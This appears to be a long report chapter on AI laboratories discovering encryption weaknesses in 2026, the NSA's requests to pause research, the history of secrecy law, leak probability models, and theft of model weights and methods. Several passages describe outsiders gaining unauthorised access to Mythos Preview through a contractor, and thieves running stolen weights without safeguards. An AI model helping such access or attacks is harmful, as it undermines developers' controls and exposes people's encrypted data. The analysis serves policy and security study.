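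Anthropic could follow roughly the usual disclosure procedure with HAWK, telling the designers about a month before it published the attack. Nobody was relying on the scheme yet, so publication put no one's messages at risk.

The undisclosed weaknesses don't fit the procedure as well. They are in mathematics that many systems share, and no single organisation maintains it the way Mozilla maintains Firefox. A replacement already exists, but thousands of organisations have to install it, and the companies cannot brief all of them without the secret getting out. The US government heard first, and at least one infrastructure company, Cloudflare, knew by the day of the public warning.

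Who is told first matters because those who hear early can protect themselves while others are still exposed. They may also be able to exploit the news by trading on it or, if they are governments, by reading other countries' messages before those countries upgrade. Briefing more organisations reduces that advantage but makes a leak more likely. A public warning is fairer and helps organisations that need to switch together, but it also starts the race to rediscover the method.

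OpenAI and Anthropic have not set a date for publishing their methods. A fixed date would pressure slow organisations to upgrade and eventually let outsiders check the claim. It would also expose any organisation that missed the deadline, and any old messages that someone had already copied, which no upgrade can protect.

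## How states try to make a capability secret

The US government heard about the encryption weaknesses before the public did. In the autumn of 2026 the National Security Agency asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their AI research on breaking encryption. Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request. American law gives the government substantial control over nuclear secrets and its own information, but much less over mathematics that a private company discovers with its own money.

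### Why a government wants control

A government that learns of a dangerous capability usually wants to keep it from rivals. VandeHei reports that some American intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

The government may also want to use the capability. Newspaper sources, summarised in Russian by Mail.ru's *СМИ*, said Anthropic sent about six engineers to the NSA to help it adapt Mythos to particular tasks. Another source said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

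Officials also need time to protect their own systems. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that this happened during authorised testing, though many people online took it for a real intrusion. The article adds that the NSA has issued no statement about it. A government that had seen such a test would want to repair its networks before anyone else got a similar model.

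An intelligence agency's aims of spying and defending networks conflict, because a public warning also protects the people it spies on. Early on, secrecy suits both the agency's codebreakers and the people who defend its networks, so the conflict appears only when someone has to decide when to warn everybody else. In the encryption case, the NSA gave a warning sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

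### What American law covers

The strongest American secrecy law covers only nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, "Restricted Data" means all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and on using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government file. The government can ask a court to stop publication, and anyone who discloses the data to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

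The secrecy rules in the US Atomic Energy Act would apply to a new nuclear bomb design worked out by an AI model, but not to a new method of breaking encryption. Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, said in 1978 that he would like the same authority over cryptography that the Department of Energy had over atomic research, but Congress never gave it to him.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any subject, but only if someone applies for a patent. When a defence agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for up to a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. An inventor who violates an order risks two years in prison. A company can avoid an order by not applying for a patent, and it has little reason to apply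 if it wants to hide a mathematical method.

The act also does little once an invention has been discussed publicly. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the US Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. They had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing the secret behind it, and had already lectured on the method. The office withdrew the order within weeks, reportedly after the NSA intervened on their side.

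Most other official secrets depend on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Under this order, an official can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A practical attack on widely used encryption is clearly related to national security, so the companies can rely more on the ownership rule than on the basic research rule. The NSA can classify its own analysis of what OpenAI found, but it can't classify OpenAI's notebooks just because it finds them alarming. It might be able to classify them if the researchers worked under a government contract.

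Export controls apply directly to private technology. The Commerce Department treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Its control list includes products designed to defeat encryption and the technology for developing them. However, the rules exempt published information and fundamental research, which means research whose results scientists ordinarily share and whose authors have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened any claim to the fundamental research exemption when they decided to withhold their methods. A company that voluntarily agrees to keep its research secret for the government may therefore subject that research to mandatory controls.

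The controls also cut off users they are not aimed at. In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* called the order the first export control on an AI model. Anthropic could not check everyone's nationality, so it disabled both models. The NSA lost access to Mythos 5, which it was using to look for software flaws, according to a New York Times report summarised in L'Antidiplomatico's *La NSA perde l'accesso a uno strumento chiave di IA*.

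The US Constitution limits how far these rules can restrict publishers. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court then withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000, before the court had issued a final ruling.

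### The Progressive, 1979

The government's best-known attempt to enforce the born-secret rule delayed a magazine article by about six months. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had used encyclopedias, interviews and official tours of weapons plants to figure out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy saw a draft before *The Progressive* could publish it, and objected that it contained Restricted Data.

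Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication of the article on 9 March 1979 and extended the ban on 26 March. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since an individual could not build a hydrogen bomb at home. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". In the search model's terms, he was worried about hints that rule out approaches.

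The ban was hard to sustain because other people could do what Morland had done. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with similar information, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the case, set out his own reconstruction in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A paper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

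By suing, the government drew far more attention to the article than *The Progressive* could have, and confirmed that Morland was right about something important. The six-month delay in publication seems to have achieved little. Five countries already had hydrogen bombs, and nobody has identified another that built one with Morland's help, although such a country would be unlikely to disclose it. An appeals court heard arguments but never ruled, so the courts have still not fully tested whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

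### Asking cryptographers to wait

The NSA had no such law to enforce in cryptography. It first tried to discourage publication in 1977, when one of its employees warned a professional society that presenting papers on the subject might break export law. Researchers protested, and Inman then asked the universities for a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, and the author could refuse. The computer scientist George Davida dissented. He had received a secrecy order for a cipher device in 1978, and officials had lifted it after an outcry.

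The arrangement gave the NSA early notice of new research but seems to have kept very little of it secret. The agency objected to few papers, and its objections did not always prevent publication. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on some new ciphers. Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. Someone with a copy then passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet that summer, and Merkle presented the work at a conference in 1990. So the request delayed open discussion of the ciphers by months at most.

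By the 1990s the NSA's own staff were relying on the open literature. A cryptographer who had worked there told the security writer Bruce Schneier that many of his colleagues kept Schneier's textbook by their desks and could consult it but not cite it. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) thinks the NSA both feared the book and found it useful because it made academic cryptography understandable to non-mathematicians.

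### IBM's sixteen years

IBM kept a far more valuable secret for much longer. In 1974, while its researchers were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), they discovered an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker chooses many pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has them encrypted, and compares the results. If the cipher is weak, some differences between the encrypted versions turn up more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use the pattern to work out parts of the key.

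IBM designed the lookup tables in the DES cipher to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, the company published the tables but not the reasons behind them. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the attack independently and presented it publicly in 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the company had known about it for twenty years. He explained that publishing the design criteria would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and would have reduced an American advantage over other countries.

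The silence lasted 16 years, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much of an advantage it protected, because Soviet cryptographers might also have found the method and kept it secret. The harm is easier to see. Designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers with no defence against the attack, such as FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT published in 1987. IBM's refusal to explain the tables also led outsiders to suspect that the NSA had hidden a back door in DES, although the tables made the cipher stronger.

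IBM had unusually good conditions for keeping a secret. Few people outside government studied ciphers in 1974, and nobody announced that a powerful new attack existed, so outsiders had no evidence that there was one to find. Even so, keeping the secret for sixteen years was exceptional. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented essentially the RSA encryption system in 1973. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three academics in Massachusetts had reinvented the system by 1977.

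OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position than IBM or GCHQ because they have said publicly that their weaknesses exist, and two companies found them separately within months.

### The pause of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing the attacks its models found, with full methods. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), the NSA later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. OpenAI had reportedly already sealed off its cryptography work from the rest of the company. The NSA had also spent months using AI to examine encryption standards and was keeping the results secret. Faisal adds that the request came weeks before rumours of a broken cipher began to spread.

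Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google had paused as well, effectively stopping in November. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Reuters gave no starting date for OpenAI. Boursorama carried the report in French.

VandeHei wrote in Axios that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them had, while Reuters' sources said all three had. One of those sources described the leading American companies as practically at a standstill. But Agence France-Presse, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), wrote that the joint statement of 5 December appeared to confirm that encryption tests were continuing.

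These accounts may be compatible. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release. They could keep doing this but stop trying to turn what they find into better attacks. The exception for a small team would also allow some research to continue. Anthropic's release of four lattice papers on 30 November doesn't settle the question, since its researchers could have done the work before October.

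Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering permanent rules and had shown them to the companies. Under those rules, people doing sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies would need government security clearances, and the NSA would be the first to hear of any significant discovery. The companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find flaws in cryptographic algorithms.

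Reuters could not establish whether security clearances would be formally required, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for sensitive work that it commissions, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The Commerce Department has traditionally been responsible for controlling the spread of American cryptography. Reuters judged that mandatory clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the failed controls of the 1990s.

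The government could not require clearances for privately funded mathematics under the existing executive order alone. It would need contracts with the companies, a new export rule, a new law, or the companies' consent, which it already has in part. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

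### Secret tests for new models

The government has also kept secret how it tests new AI models. Following an executive order in June, the White House finished a voluntary testing framework by its deadline of 1 August. The framework gives officials a 30-day preview of the most powerful models (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The White House classified the benchmarks and the thresholds that models have to meet. It also refused to publish the framework itself, which was not classified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still refusing in early November (The Information, November 2026, "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework").

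The government can keep its tests and thresholds secret much more easily than it can control a company's research, because it wrote the tests and can classify its own work. It has sensible reasons to do so, since a company that had the questions could train a model to do well on them, and a list of thresholds would show foreign governments which abilities American officials fear most. But when both are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was easy.

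A Semafor columnist acknowledged the critics' point that governments don't approve medicines or test cars in secret, but he still defended the secrecy. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, a model that has been through the framework is not necessarily safer.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. His sources are unnamed, and he does not identify the models or explain what rejection means when the testing is officially voluntary. A company that depends on the government for contracts and export permissions might find it hard to refuse an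 informal request, so the request could have much the same effect as a ban, but without a written decision the company could challenge in court.

### The objections

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan was bound to fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. He believes nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the interruption, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

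There is a little evidence of such foreign research, though it is weaker than its promoters suggest. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) reprints a social media post about the Chinese company MiniMax. According to the post, MiniMax published an attack on ARADI, a cipher designed by the NSA, on the day news of the NSA's request broke. The post's author wrote that MiniMax had broken the cipher, but by his own description the attack reached only eight of its sixteen rounds. If the post is accurate, a Chinese laboratory is doing and publishing the same type of work as Anthropic's attack on seven-round AES. It doesn't follow that any Chinese laboratory has found the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are hiding.

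Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, makes a narrower objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks laboratories should be careful about how they disclose attacks on systems in use. But she opposes slowing the discoveries themselves, since people trust modern cryptography largely because it has survived decades of open attack. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, a technology for computing on encrypted data that relies mainly on lattices. This gives her a commercial interest in what people believe about the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

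A pause also stops researchers from learning which systems are strong. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, the Cryptography Incident Review Group urged AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the laboratories had spent on each. An organisation choosing a replacement for RSA would benefit from knowing that a leading model had tried for months to break a candidate and failed. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking encryption, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and could still change which ones it adopted.

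The proposed clearances would also cause a problem for the laboratories, which employ cryptographers from all over the world. Under the NSA's rules, the companies would have to seek waivers for foreign cryptographers or keep them out of important research. One of Reuters' sources said some of them might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

The demand to hear first raises the most suspicion, because the NSA both protects American codes and breaks other people's. Soghoian said that one never knows whether the sword or the shield is in charge. Freedom Bunker recounts that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a federal standard. Software makes keys from the unpredictable values such a generator supplies, so anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys. NIST withdrew its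 recommendation in 2014. The next year the network equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered its software. Researchers later showed that the intruders had replaced a number in Juniper's version of Dual_EC with one of their own, which let them decrypt customers' traffic through a weakness that only the NSA was supposed to be able to exploit.

### The case for delay

The case for a pause does not depend on the mathematics staying secret for long. Defenders already know what to install, but they need time to install it. A few months' delay could matter a great deal to organisations that, like OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to finish upgrading in the first half of 2027. Finding a second or third way to break RSA would not speed up those upgrades, but it would give thieves another method to steal.

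Theft is a realistic concern. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below the third level of the RAND research institute's five-level security scale, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). At that level they can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states.

How much a pause helps depends on how quickly foreign laboratories would find the attacks without stealing them. Suppose defenders need a year, a foreign laboratory has a 3% chance each month of finding a usable attack, and spies have a 4% chance each month of stealing one. An adversary then has about a 57% chance of having an attack by the end of the year. If a pause halves the risk of theft, that chance falls to 46%. But if the foreign laboratory has a 10% chance each month of finding an attack, the same pause lowers the adversary's chance only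 from 83% to 78%. These numbers are invented, and halving the risk of theft may be optimistic, because a pause doesn't protect what the companies have already written down. Still, the more seriously one takes Soghoian's objection, the less one should expect a pause to help, even if it works as the NSA intends.

Delaying publication is easier to defend than delaying research. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the public should have waited patiently in November while outside cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's lattice results. Critics blamed the secrecy for the panic, but Anthropic published the work in full within weeks.

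The NSA's request had no reported end date and seems to have covered attacks on both old and new systems. A pause limited to attacks on RSA and elliptic curves would meet some of the objections, since defenders are already abandoning those systems and gain little from further attacks on them. Researchers could keep testing the post-quantum replacements, where an undiscovered flaw would do the most damage. The two kinds of research might be hard to separate in practice, because a model that gets better at attacking lattice-based systems may well get better at attacking RSA too.

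## How secrets leak as their value rises

A pause on research protects a method only if the people who already know it keep quiet. News that a capability exists makes secrecy harder, because the details become more valuable to rivals and spies. More people also learn them, since governments want briefings, outside experts have to check the claim, and engineers need to know what to protect.

### Existence, methods and weights

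Outsiders can learn that a capability exists, learn the method behind it, get into a running model, or copy the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a thief who copied the weights could get much of what the developer spent billions of dollars to build, and could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

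| What gets out | What the recipient can do | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Decide whether to search | The method |
| Method | Repeat the work | Computing power, and often skill |
| Access to a running model | Use it until the developer notices | A way to keep it |
| Weights | Run the model indefinitely | Chips to run it on |

Model weights are hard to steal quietly because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them at 10 megabytes a second takes more than two days, and a developer can limit how much data leaves its network. A mathematical attack on encryption might fit in a 30-page document, and someone who understands it can leave with the main idea memorized. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect the models that found the encryption weaknesses much better than they protect the findings.

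### A simple leak model

Suppose N people know a secret, and each independently has a chance p of leaking it in any one year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t). Doubling the number of people raises this chance as much as doubling the time.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and he overestimated how many people knew so that he would get a lower bound. His lowest figure, about 4 in a million, came from PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. His highest, 245 in a million, came from unreliable forensic work at the FBI.

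| People who know | Years | Chance of a leak at the PRISM rate | Chance of a leak at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 4.0% | 91% |

(Grimes used a slightly different formula, which gives 86% in the last case.)

The PRISM rate is hard to believe. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing about the programme, but *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) objects that the true number could have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 100, the same method gives a p of about 0.0012, and even a group of 50 would have a 6% chance of a leak each year. Robbins also points out that Grimes had only three cases, all of them exposed. Leaving out secrets that never came out pushes the estimate of p up. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016),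 posted on the journal's website, points out a separate error that affects only groups whose size changes over time.

These rates may not apply to AI companies for other reasons too. Government employees can go to prison for revealing secrets, while AI researchers often move between competing companies and know people at several of them. But the scandals Grimes studied all involved conduct that some insiders thought was wrong, and a company that hides a dangerous method may be doing what most of its staff want. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, such as foreign hackers.

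A constant p also leaves out the effect of news. Suppose 50 people know a method and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, so the risk of a leak that year is 4.9%. After an announcement, briefings raise the number of people to 400, and the higher price of the details raises each person's chance to 0.3%. The risk of a leak within a year rises to 70%.

### Ideology: Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both worked at Los Alamos, and both gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb out of conviction. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis. Hall was 19 when he approached Soviet agents in October 1944, and he later said he had been afraid of what an American monopoly might lead to. Neither knew about the other, so Moscow could check their accounts against each other. This was valuable because Beria suspected that the Americans were planting false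 information.

Historians disagree about how much time this saved. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, instead of 1949. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that the spies had saved at least 18 months. But Holloway also describes a severe uranium shortage early in the Soviet programme, and a stolen design is less useful without the uranium to build it.

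American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet telegrams in 1950, but the government never charged him, largely because using the telegrams in court would have revealed that it could read them. An AI researcher who didn't want one country to be able to read everyone's messages might reason much as Hall did.

### Money

In the best-known criminal cases over AI trade secrets, the engineers were drawn by the prospect of a new business. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres in 2022 and 2023, while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. He avoided detection partly by pasting the material into Apple Notes and saving it as PDFs before uploading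 it. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, to 18 months in prison for taking a confidential file before he left to start a company that Uber bought. President Trump pardoned him in 2021. Neither man was convicted of taking model weights.

The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes an unproven case in which federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. It reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

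### Conscience and credit

Snowden exposed PRISM because he thought it was wrong, and insiders with similar motives exposed Grimes's other two cases. Keeping an encryption weakness secret while people upgrade is easier to defend than the secrecy in any of those three cases. But an employee might stop thinking it was justified if it lasted for years and seemed to serve the NSA's codebreakers more than the public.

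Researchers also want credit for their discoveries. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, partly to be first and partly because it thought the news was already out. On 22 April it reported in *Nature* that fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

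A researcher can now publish a hash of a result, as Anthropic did with software flaws, and later prove they had the result on that date. This weakens one reason for publishing early, but a hash doesn't bring a job offer or the admiration of colleagues who can't read the work. OpenAI and Anthropic are also withholding their exact discovery dates, so for now the public can't tell which company's researchers were first.

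### Trading on a secret

An insider can profit from a secret without telling anyone. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell from above $59,000 on the afternoon of the NSA's warning to $48,260 two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). Someone who knew about the warning in advance and bet $1 million on a fall could have made roughly $180,000, or several times as much with borrowed money. The price fall is not evidence that anyone did this.

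The temptation to trade on the secret grows with each briefing, and the law does not treat everyone who knows it alike. US law bars federal employees from using non-public government information to trade commodity futures, including bitcoin futures. For an outside cryptographer who has agreed to review a result, or a friend who overhears, the legality of a trade depends largely on whether the trader broke a duty to keep the information confidential.

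### How Mythos got out

The first Mythos leak was an accident. Nolan reported that Anthropic had left the draft announcement in a public data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. The company's publishing system made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting, and Anthropic blamed human error. Days later, it accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool, Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026). The first leak revealed that Mythos existed, but neither leak exposed the model's weights.

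In the next leak, a handful of outsiders in a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it. One member worked as, or for, a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from information about the company's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group was still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and told Bloomberg it had no evidence that its own systems had been affected, according to Tech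 Brew (2026).

David Lindner, a corporate security chief, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". The leak model, with 2,000 people and the FBI rate, gives only about a 0.13% chance of a leak on the first day. One incident can't establish the right value of p, but it suggests that Grimes's rates are far too low for a model that contractors can reach over a network. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence.

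Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). This let more defenders repair their software, but it also meant more people could leak access. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, summarising the New York Times, describes a representative of a Chinese think tank pressing Anthropic officials for access to the model at a closed meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

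### From private briefings to the press

The encryption secret lasted longer, for months, according to VandeHei. Outsiders had reason to be suspicious well before it came out, because OpenAI was publishing other mathematics. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that more than 300 new results from an internal model had worried some of the world's leading cryptographers.

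Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* reports that by late November cryptocurrency investors were following rumours about a discovery that Anthropic had shared with a few experts. The rumours had spread from a real briefing, but that briefing turned out to be about a different secret, the harmless lattice work.

On 30 November, the day Anthropic published that work, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported an instruction from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* gives more of the leaked message. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and told staff not to ask the company's models about cryptography. Lattice cryptography was one of the subjects to avoid. Work on breaking encryption would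 reportedly continue on a need-to-know basis. OpenAI has not confirmed the message.

Chen had to name the subject he wanted researchers to avoid. His instruction may have protected the details, but it gave everyone who received it a reason to wonder what OpenAI had found. One of them, or someone they told, gave the message to a reporter.

The NSA issued its public warning two days later. The New York Times and the Financial Times, whose report HeadTopics summarised, then revealed that the agency had asked for a pause. On 5 December the companies confirmed that the weaknesses existed. In less than a week, the press had reported one company's internal instruction and then the government's private request, without publishing any of the methods.

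Some of the anonymous sources may have had permission to talk. An official who wanted organisations to upgrade quickly, or a company that opposed the pause, had reason to help a reporter. The leak model covers only people who break a confidence, so it can't explain authorised disclosures.

Secondhand accounts also made the secret sound more dangerous. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reported that the companies had developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards, while VandeHei reported that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could. A foreign government that believed the Free Press Journal's account would value the method more.

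### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival train its own model on a stronger model's answers without stealing anything from the developer's computers. American developers have accused DeepSeek of doing this to their models. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

A rival can distil a model only from the answers it can get. A company that buys access to Claude Fable 5 can copy some of its general ability, but Anthropic's safeguards block most of the answers that would teach a model to hack. Nobody can distil an unreleased model without first gaining access to it. Distillation can help a rival build better models, which might in time find the encryption weaknesses, but it doesn't itself reveal them.

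### Whether a laboratory can resist a state

Someone who wants the encryption methods sooner would have to steal them. RAND (2024) identified 38 ways of stealing model weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. In one of its examples, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance.

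According to The Free Press Journal, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that neither company fully meets even the third of RAND's five security levels, which is well below what they need against China. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either.

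Wide internal access makes a spy's work easier. The Indian Express reports that anyone who could open OpenAI's code could also see technical details of many of the company's projects. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems and that the shared code store does not contain model weights, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The methods may be more exposed than the weights, particularly now that anyone with access to a large collection of documents can have an AI agent search it. Prosecutors say the engineer accused of hiding the recorder had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

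Better security takes time away from research. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to the Israeli news site Ynet (2026). In August OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. In the race models, security is a precaution like any other, and a company that expects a rival to catch up in weeks is tempted to do less of it. But poor security also helps the rival catch up faster, which gives the leader a selfish reason to improve its security.

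Ynet found no evidence in the Financial Times report that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. This is weak reassurance, because a competent spy agency would try to hide a theft, and companies don't always announce the intrusions they find. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed technical details. The company told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*.

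### Closing the way out for whistleblowers

While working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner criticised its security as too weak against foreign states. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He says the dismissal was politically motivated, and the company denies that it was connected to his criticism. Whichever account is right, employees who see a serious danger need a way to report it that the company doesn't control.

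American law protects some people who disclose secrets. Since 2016, people have been able to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Neither law gives employees a general right to disclose secrets to a newspaper.

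Official secrecy would narrow these routes further. If the government adopted the NSA's proposed security clearances and also classified the research, anyone who told an uncleared lawyer or state official about a method could be committing a federal crime. The government could also end a researcher's career by withdrawing their clearance, and courts have generally refused to review the merits of such decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. A cleared researcher could still go to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. These options matter most when the complaint is that the NSA itself is keeping a weakness secret for too long.

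Closing official routes for complaints may also cause more leaks. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work before he exposed it, as Grimes recounts. In the earlier example of 400 people who each have a 0.3% chance of leaking, adding five cleared officials to hear complaints would raise the total risk by less than half a percentage point. If being able to complain to them reduced each person's chance of leaking to 0.25%, the total risk would fall from 70% to about 64%.

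## What investors infer from news of a dangerous capability

Investors also heard the warnings about encryption and had to decide within hours what the warnings meant for prices. Most knew no more about the weaknesses than the rest of the public. But prices record when and how people reacted with money at stake, and they can show which firms investors expected to gain or lose from a dangerous capability.

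### Who gains and who loses

A dangerous capability can raise the value of the company that developed it, because customers may pay for something no rival can offer. Investors may also take it as a sign that the company is ahead in general. Firms that sell defences gain if their customers need more protection, but lose if the AI system can do their work more cheaply. Owners of anything the capability threatens also lose. Bitcoin is especially exposed, since no bank or other authority can reverse a theft.

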